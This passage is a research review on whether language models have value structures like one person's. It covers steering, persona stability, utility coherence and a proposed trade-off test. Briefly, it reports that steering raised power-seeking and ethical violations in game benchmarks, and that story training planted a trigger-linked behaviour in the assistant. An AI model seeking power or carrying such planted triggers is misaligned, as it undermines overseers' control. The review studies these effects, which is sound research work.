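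Han and colleagues' dilemmas bring values into conflict. In one, a team leader must decide whether to ask a colleague with problems at home to work overtime before a deadline. Without steering, the model suggested talking to him and perhaps offering flexible hours. With the benevolence direction added, it advised her not to ask him, but still proposed rearranging the work so that everyone could meet the deadline. GPT-4o-mini judged only which answer expressed the target value more strongly, so its judgments don't measure how much achievement the model would give up for benevolence.

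The same researchers found clearer signs of a fall in power-seeking when they tested Qwen2.5-7B on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games in which players can gain power by unethical means. Adding the prompted benevolence direction reduced power-seeking by 3.1%, and adding the intrinsic one reduced it by 3.2%. The prompted power direction increased power-seeking by 11.3% and ethical violations by 12.3%, while the intrinsic one increased them by 6.6% and 9.0%. Because the model is making choices in a story, similar wording is a less plausible explanation for these results than for questionnaire answers. But a direction could have the same effect by turning the player into a kinder character or by making the same character give kindness more weight.

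In their earlier *Value Portrait* study, Han and colleagues used prompts instead of directions. When they told GPT-4o to prioritize power, its score for universalism fell by 1.10 and its score for achievement rose by 0.49. Because the scores are centered on their average, a rise in power alone would lower the other nine, but by at most 0.5 each on a six-point scale. Universalism therefore probably fell in the raw ratings too. The prompt also introduced a different persona, one who puts power first.

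### Steering with the role held fixed

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the model's activations while keeping its role the same. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express a list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts, so a researcher can amplify one without changing the others.

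They wrote 125 roles, each with a name, gender, job and personality type, and tested Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B on 17 traits from a collection of psychological questionnaires. In each model, they picked 25 features that were active on the words "your values" in the prompt and amplified them a hundredfold, one at a time. Comparing a role's answers with and without a feature amplified shows how that feature affects the role.

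When a feature affected a trait, it usually moved the trait in the same direction in most of the affected roles. The proportions of roles in which the trait rose, fell or stayed the same were also similar for new roles and new questions. This is some evidence for the homogeneity needed for inferences about an individual. But part of the similarity comes from roles in which the trait didn't change, since these also count toward the match.

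Changing the role altered an average of 14.6 of the 17 traits in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while amplifying a feature altered 4.3 and 4.2. A persona evidently brings a whole set of traits with it, so an experiment that changes the persona along with the target value will produce many side effects that don't come from the value itself.

Kang and colleagues also drew a causal graph for each model, with arrows from each trait to the traits it supposedly influences. They used the Peter–Clark algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if the two become independent once other variables are taken into account. It then works out the direction of some of the remaining links. To test the graphs, they checked how often a trait changed when the target changed, separately for traits downstream of the target in the graph and for all others.

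| Model and method | Predicted to change | Not predicted to change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, new role | 69% | 56% |
| Gemma, amplified feature | 57% | 51% |
| Llama, new role | 57% | 47% |
| Llama, amplified feature | 74% | 46% |

The graph for Llama predicted the effects of features reasonably well, while the one for Gemma added little. Both did better than a graph that GPT-4o drew from Schwartz's theory and common sense. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structure differs from that of humans. But GPT-4o's graph was a guess that used no human data, whereas the other two were fitted to answers from the same models they were tested on.

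The arrows are also uncertain. Kang and colleagues fitted each graph to 2,525 rows, one for every combination of a feature with a training role or no role. These rows mix differences between roles with the effects of features. The basic version of the algorithm assumes that no unmeasured cause influences several traits at once, but a role can. If engineers score high on one trait and low on another, the graph may contain an arrow between the two traits even when neither affects the other.

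The feature experiments avoid this problem, but they don't show whether opposing values fall. The percentages include changes in either direction, and most of the 17 traits aren't Schwartz values. Social cynicism and anxiety disorder, for instance, have no opposite on his circle.

Keeping the same role description may not keep the same persona, since a name, a job and a personality type leave much unspecified. In Andreas's experiment with the invented encyclopedia, setting the activations to those typical of A articles made B statements rare, but only by selecting a different author for the model to imitate.

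Researchers would need to add detail to the roles, report uncentered scores, and compare any fall in the opposite value with the effect of steering equally strongly along an unrelated direction. They would need that comparison because strong steering also makes a model less competent.

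## Whether a model's value structure can be read as one agent's

A clean result from such an experiment would show that strengthening one value inside a model weakens its opposite. It wouldn't settle whose values they are, since the model could be portraying a conflict that belongs to a character. The reasoning that attributes the conflict to the model itself has four steps:

1. The relations among a model's values match the human value circle.
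2. In people, the circle reflects conflicts that each person has to resolve.
3. Similar patterns have similar causes.
4. So the model has values that conflict as one agent's do.

The first step holds only for some ways of collecting the answers. A circle appears when researchers combine the answers of many simulated people, and a partial one appears among the value directions of some networks. Models that answered without a persona didn't produce a recognizable circle, which is partly why Rozen and colleagues wouldn't treat them as individuals. In practice, "the model's values" mostly refers to the values of its personas.

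The evidence for the second step is stronger. Repeated surveys and experiments suggest that values compete within a typical person, although the pattern is less consistent for some values and some people.

The third step is the weakest. An effect is good evidence for a cause only if the other likely causes would have produced something different. For a model, the main rival explanation is that it learned the pattern from people's writing. By Bayes' rule,

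$$\frac{P(\text{own conflicts}\mid\text{circle})}{P(\text{learned pattern}\mid\text{circle})}=\frac{P(\text{circle}\mid\text{own conflicts})}{P(\text{circle}\mid\text{learned pattern})}\times\frac{P(\text{own conflicts})}{P(\text{learned pattern})}$$

Suppose a model with conflicts of its own would show a circle 90% of the time, and a model that had only learned how people vary would show one 85% of the time. If the two explanations started out equally likely, seeing the circle would raise the probability of the first from 50% to only 51%. For human respondents, the second explanation is far less plausible from the start, because people aren't trained on billions of sentences to predict what others will say.

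Lin applies a strict condition that Borsboom and colleagues proposed in 2004. A questionnaire measures an attribute only if the respondent has the attribute and changes in it cause changes in the score. A questionnaire that meets this condition for people may not meet it for a model, even if the model's answers are statistically similar to people's. Lin describes GPT models that seemed to share human moral preferences, such as saving more lives. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed.

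Even if the third step held, it would lead to the wrong conclusion. The human circle comes from thousands of people, each with their own conflicts, so by the same reasoning a circle across 300 personas would point to 300 conflicted agents rather than one.

A better version of the third step is that, to predict what someone torn between two values will write next, a model may need an internal process that works somewhat like that person's conflict. The patterns would then have similar causes. But the process would run whenever the model wrote as such a person, so the conflict might still belong to the character. Whether it could also belong to the model depends on whether anything in the model stays the same across characters.

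### One respondent or many perspectives

Researchers who give a model one questionnaire and report the result as its values are treating the model as an individual. This is reasonable if its answers stay much the same when nothing relevant has changed. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested for this consistency with more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics. They compared answers across rewordings of a question, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations between four languages. Large models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, were fairly consistent. On rewordings and related questions, they were at least as consistent as 165 human participants.

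Llama 3's inconsistency across related questions varied by topic. It averaged 0.19 on a scale where 0 means identical answers, but was about 0.4 for euthanasia and 0 for women's rights. The human participants averaged 0.29 and varied between topics in a similar way. The version of Llama 3 without later training averaged 0.12 and varied much less.

It would be odd if a model trained only to continue text by many authors had the most settled opinions, and the measure may explain the result. Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave each answer, so a model that was nearly undecided about everything would look highly consistent. Consistent opinions also don't imply consistent trade-offs. A model could support both privacy and public safety under every wording of the question and still have no settled view of how much privacy to give up for safety.

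In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) argue that a model holds many perspectives at once and that any prompt brings out one of them. They reject the view that the model is an individual. Their idea resembles the mixture of authors, but a perspective in their sense is broader than a character, since a log file or a program written by thousands of people also has one.

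To test the idea, they gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT a Schwartz questionnaire in contexts unrelated to values. In one experiment, the model first had a short conversation about chess, history, poetry, grammar or jokes. In another, the questions appeared as chat, a configuration file, LaTeX, or Python or C++ code. Both changes shifted the scores on all ten values. In a third, a Wikipedia paragraph about a music genre, placed before the questions, shifted the scores on every value except power.

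These shifts are awkward for the idea of an individual, but they are weaker evidence about value structure. People's values also shift from one activity to the next, and the test of the circle is whether a rise in one value goes with a fall in its opposite. Presenting the questions as C++ code lowered benevolence, universalism and self-direction compared with chat. The three are neighbours on the circle, so this could be a coherent move away from one side of it. The unusual format could also have made the answers depend less on the questions' content, which would lower all three because chatbots usually rate them highly.

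A later study, *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), separates two kinds of stability that the word "consistent" can mean. It tested 21 models, some of them playing 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people. Rank-order stability means that the personas keep their order on one value, for example that Gandalf still scores above Gollum on benevolence after a conversation about chess. Ipsative stability means that one respondent's values keep their order, so that Gandalf, for instance, still puts benevolence above power.

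| | Highest among the models | Human children, ages 10 to 12 | Human adults, ages 20 to 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-order stability, fictional characters | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Rank-order stability, real people | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Ipsative stability, no persona | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The human scores cover years of growing up, while the model scores cover only changes in the topic of conversation. Kovač and colleagues therefore treat a model score below the human one as a real failure, and a higher score as weak evidence of stability. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct had the highest score on all three measures.

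When this model played the fictional characters for longer, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to 0.15 after 43. Ipsative stability hardly changed. The two results fit together if all the personas share a common profile. Let a persona's score on a value be the sum of the model's usual score for that value, the persona's own departure from it, and an effect of the context. If these three parts are independent and have variances $M$, $D$ and $E$, then

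$$\text{ipsative stability}=\frac{M+D}{M+D+E},\qquad \text{rank-order stability}=\frac{D}{D+E}$$

With $M=4$, $D=1$ and $E=1$, ipsative stability is 0.83 and rank-order stability is 0.50. If the personas lose most of what distinguishes them, so that $D$ shrinks to 0.2, ipsative stability falls only to 0.81, but rank-order stability falls to 0.17. Kovač and colleagues found that the personas had drifted toward a similar profile.

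A model told to be Gandalf has much the same priorities as a model told to be Gollum, which is some support for the view that one profile underlies the personas. In the same study, every model with later training had higher ipsative stability than its untuned version, the opposite of what Moore and colleagues found. The studies probably conflict because they used different measures, since a nearly undecided model has no clear order of values to preserve.

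Neither kind of stability shows that two values trade off against each other. In the earlier example, Anna's ratings of power and universalism have perfect ipsative stability, even though they rise and fall together.

### How later training could leave one character

What developers do after pretraining plausibly explains the drift toward a common profile. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They compare the model to an author or actor and say that users are talking to the character.

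The arithmetic of training shows how a population could shrink to one. Suppose a pretrained model writes as author $a$ with probability $p(a)$. A common method rewards good answers and penalizes the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal solution, the probability of each answer $x$ gets multiplied by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and rescaled, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The weights of the authors then become

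$$p'(a)\propto p(a)\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x)/\beta}\mid a\big]$$

Suppose a careful adviser and a provocateur are equally likely before training, and this factor averages 20 for the adviser's answers and 1 for the provocateur's. After training, the model writes as the adviser 95% of the time. The covariance due to differences between the two is proportional to $w(1-w)$, where $w$ is the adviser's share, so it falls to less than a fifth of its original size.

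Repeated runs of one prompt would then resemble occasions in one life much more closely than before, so a correlation across them would be better evidence about one character's trade-offs. The calculation doesn't show whether the adviser has any such trade-offs, or what they are.

*Value Drifts* (2025) traces most of a model's value profile to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example conversations. Training on people's preferences between answers usually changed the profile little, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express similar values. In the formula, authors whose answers earn equal rewards keep their shares. When the researchers built datasets in which the preferred and rejected answers expressed very different values, preference training could override the earlier profile.

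Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the selected character inside three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the default assistant, which lay near one end of the range. The researchers subtracted the average role's activations from the default assistant's and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

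The character seems to form before a model is trained as an assistant. When Lu and colleagues steered two pretrained models along the axis, the models wrote more like therapists, consultants and other helpful people. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the finished model. An assistant's value structure could therefore also come from pretraining, which fits the finding that value directions formed a clearer circle before tuning.

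Lu and colleagues conclude that later training only loosely ties a model to this character, its default persona. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four kinds of subject, with another model playing the user. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or in which the user pressed them about their own nature.

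The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where a model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer moved from the previous one. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before, whereas a person who becomes upset in an argument usually stays upset for a while. These two influences can't be cleanly separated, because each message also depends on the conversation so far.

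To keep a model from drifting, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for its activations along the axis and raised any that fell below it. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that impose a harmful persona, with no loss on tests of ability. Under that restriction, a developer has better grounds for treating the model's runs as coming from one character.

A model with a steady character might still not have one person's value structure. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and warns that later training may assemble the assistant from fragments of many such speakers. Such an assistant could have stable overall priorities and still trade values off differently from subject to subject. It might put a patient's safety before her freedom, as a cautious doctor would, but put freedom before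 safety when asked about police searches, as a civil-liberties lawyer would. A questionnaire score would hide these differences because it averages across subjects.

The assistant also remains open to influence from other characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on third-person stories about people and found that the characters' traits and behaviours could carry over to the assistant. In one set of stories, helpful, friendly characters talked about crows in response to a trigger. The stories contained no information about how the assistant behaves, so the model must have treated the assistant as similar to the people in them.

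All of this work concerns models whose later training mostly refines how a character talks. Developers now also train models at length on tasks such as programming and reward them for success. In the LessWrong forum version of *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks and colleagues leave open whether models will stay persona-like as this training increases or develop agency that belongs to no persona.

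### Preferences that cohere

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that models already have values in a meaningful sense. Instead of using questionnaires, they asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a single score so that the model prefers the outcome with the higher score.

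The score varies randomly from one choice to the next. If outcome $x$ has an average score $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the model should choose $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The larger the model, the better such scores predicted choices the researchers had held back. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked these models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

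This method comes closer than any value circle to measuring trade-offs, because it yields exchange rates. If the utility of $N$ units of something is $a\ln N+b$, one can calculate how many units of one thing are worth one unit of another. GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate of about ten American lives to one Japanese life, which probably nobody intended.

But coherence alone doesn't show that the preferences belong to one agent. A film site that averages thousands of ratings ranks films without any cycles, though perhaps none of its users agrees with the ranking. A model that gave each outcome the average score of its training authors would be just as coherent. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble each other more, and suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. The utilities would also become more alike if larger models were estimating the same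 average more accurately.

Crowds can also produce incoherence. Suppose a model writes as one of three people, each a third of the time.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Security | Benevolence | Freedom |
| Person 2 | Benevolence | Freedom | Security |
| Person 3 | Freedom | Security | Benevolence |

The model will choose security over benevolence, benevolence over freedom, and freedom over security, each two thirds of the time. Each author it learned from has a consistent ranking, but the model's choices form a cycle. Social choice theorists call this Condorcet's paradox.

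Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that this happens in real models. They gave seven open-weight models every possible pair from a set of 50 people and asked which of the two a runaway car should hit. They also had the models compare 50 jokes, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. If a model follows one ranking with equal noise on every item, and it chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. The models broke this rule far more often than such noise would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

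Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, which generally predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking. Their count of rankings gives less weight to rare ones. On the moral dilemmas, the count was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.6 for the pooled answers of many people, and 1 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma's ranking favored protecting children and pregnant women, as did the largest human ranking, which accounted for 59% of people's choices. Training may therefore have already reduced this model to one character, at least for dilemmas of this kind. On jokes, the same model's count was 3.1.

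Several rankings needn't mean several systems of values. OLMo 3 7B needed 4.9 rankings to compare the populations of American cities, a task that has right answers and doesn't involve values. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular cities. Similar confusion could account for some of the rankings in the moral dilemmas, and the researchers haven't yet confirmed the rankings in any other way, such as by examining activations.

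The test also doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues' model, because that model allows some outcomes to have noisier scores than others. Suppose A, B and C have average scores of 1, 0 and −1, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The formula then predicts that A is chosen over B 92% of the time and B over C 63% of the time, but A over C only 74% of the time. This breaks the rule, even though the average scores give a single ranking. But the formula can't produce true cycles. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. If that cycle isn't due to chance, no single utility function can account for it.

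Inconsistency wouldn't prove that a model contains many agents, because people are inconsistent too and we still count each person as one agent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reviews evidence that people often construct preferences when asked for them. They may choose A over B and yet rate B higher.

A more serious objection is that a model's preferences may have little effect on what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the choice experiment with seven newer models and got equally coherent results. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94% of the rest. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the task and low in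 the other.

Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the high-ranked version 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, since entries written after a plea for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. They also took the consequences into account, since their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor when the sponsor would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are no evidence that the chosen outcomes motivate the model.

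A model could still act on its preferences in ways other than trying harder. *Utility Engineering* found some agreement between scores and free-form choices. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences estimated from a model's decisions under uncertainty describe its actions much better than the preferences it states. This is a good reason to study value conflicts through decisions that require the model to give something up, and to rely less on ratings.

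In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) checked consistency by having models estimate how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two of these prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. The models' answers departed from this enough that no single utility function could summarize them.

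### A test in which neither value has to be inferred

The test below is original to this report. It specifies where a persona stands on each of two opposed values, so that a model needn't guess one from the other, and then presents a situation where acting on one value means sacrificing the other.

In one example, researchers write four versions of a diary for Marta, who is 71 and lives alone. The diaries recount past decisions without naming any value. In two of them she is careful about safety, for example by giving up cycling after a near miss, and in the other two she isn't. Within each pair, she guards her independence in one diary, for example by refusing her son's offer to manage her money, and gladly accepts the offer in the other. So security and self-direction are uncorrelated across the four diaries.

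A monitoring service now offers to reduce Marta's yearly risk of lying injured and undiscovered from 10% to 2%. In return, she has to be home by eight on some evenings each month. The researchers vary the number of evenings from run to run to find the switching point, the number at which the model, answering as Marta, accepts half the time.

They also price each value separately. In some runs Marta can pay to reduce the risk with her evenings unaffected, and in others she can pay to keep an evening free with the risk unaffected. If she will pay $q_s$ a month for each percentage point of risk and $q_f$ for each evening, a consistent Marta should give up

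$$n=\frac{8\,q_s}{q_f}$$

evenings for the 8-point reduction. With invented prices, the four versions would come out as follows.

| Marta's diary | Price of one point of risk | Price of one evening | Evenings she would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and independent | $10 | $10 | 8 |
| Careful, not independent | $10 | $5 | 16 |
| Not careful, independent | $5 | $10 | 4 |
| Neither | $5 | $5 | 8 |

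A forced choice between safety and freedom always produces a trade-off of some sort, so the bare fact that Marta gives up evenings isn't informative. It is informative whether the two prices, measured in other situations, predict how many. (A real study would price the whole reduction and several evenings together, since the tenth evening may be worth more to her than the first.)

The first and last rows of the table help show whether a model is inferring from correlations across people. Careful people tend to care less about independence, so a model that relied on this tendency would undervalue the first Marta's evenings and overvalue the last one's. If it priced an evening at $7.50 for both, the first would give up 10.7 evenings and the last 5.3. The gap between them should shrink as the diaries get longer. Researchers can't balance the four versions perfectly, so human readers of the same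 diaries would provide a benchmark.

Next, the researchers add a diary entry about Marta's neighbour, who lay on her kitchen floor for two days last week before anyone came. If the first Marta will now pay $15 for each point of risk and still pays $10 for an evening, her switching point should rise to 12. Her price for an evening might also drop at once. In people, an opposing value seems to lose importance over months of repeated conflict, so a sudden drop would more likely mean that the model had revised its estimate of what sort of woman she is.

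So far, this tests whether a model can represent conflicting values in one person. To find out whether it has such a conflict when it answers as itself, researchers would need to study decisions an assistant actually makes. For example, an adult user asks for a route for a solo winter hike and says he doesn't want to be talked out of it. The researchers gradually raise the stated risk until the assistant puts his safety before his freedom half the time. They repeat this after unrelated conversations and compare the level of risk at which it happens with the level they would predict from the assistant's other decisions.

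| View of the model | When it answers as itself | When it answers as Marta |
|---|---|---|
| One individual | Same switching point after any unrelated conversation | Follows the diary, with errors that lean toward its own priorities |
| Superposition of perspectives | Switching point moves with unrelated context | Follows the diary, with errors that depend on the context |
| Assistant character | Steady after coding or writing, less so after emotional conversations or talk about its own nature | Follows the diary at first, then drifts toward the assistant's priorities |
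| Agent with coherent preferences | Other decisions predict the switching point, including decisions with real effects | Follows the diary, with errors that lean toward its own utilities |

Some of these predictions overlap, since an individual could also have coherent preferences. The second and third views differ most clearly. If the switching point moved after an emotional conversation, and holding the activations in the assistant's usual range brought it back, the conflict would belong to the assistant character more than to whatever the context evoked.

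A model could pass the whole test by simulating a person well. Novels, memoirs and advice columns describe many people like Marta, and a model that accurately predicts what one of them would decide will make consistent trade-offs. Passing would show that the model had learned how two values compete within one person, which no correlation across personas can show. It wouldn't show that the model cares about safety or freedom.

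The same is true when the model answers as itself, because it could be working out what a consistent assistant would do. On Marks and colleagues' account, that is roughly what it always does. Under either reading, the switching point can be used to predict how the assistant will treat the hiker, provided the researchers measured it in the kind of conversation he is likely to have. The two readings give different predictions when something in the conversation brings out a different character, because a simulated assistant's priorities might then disappear along with the assistant.
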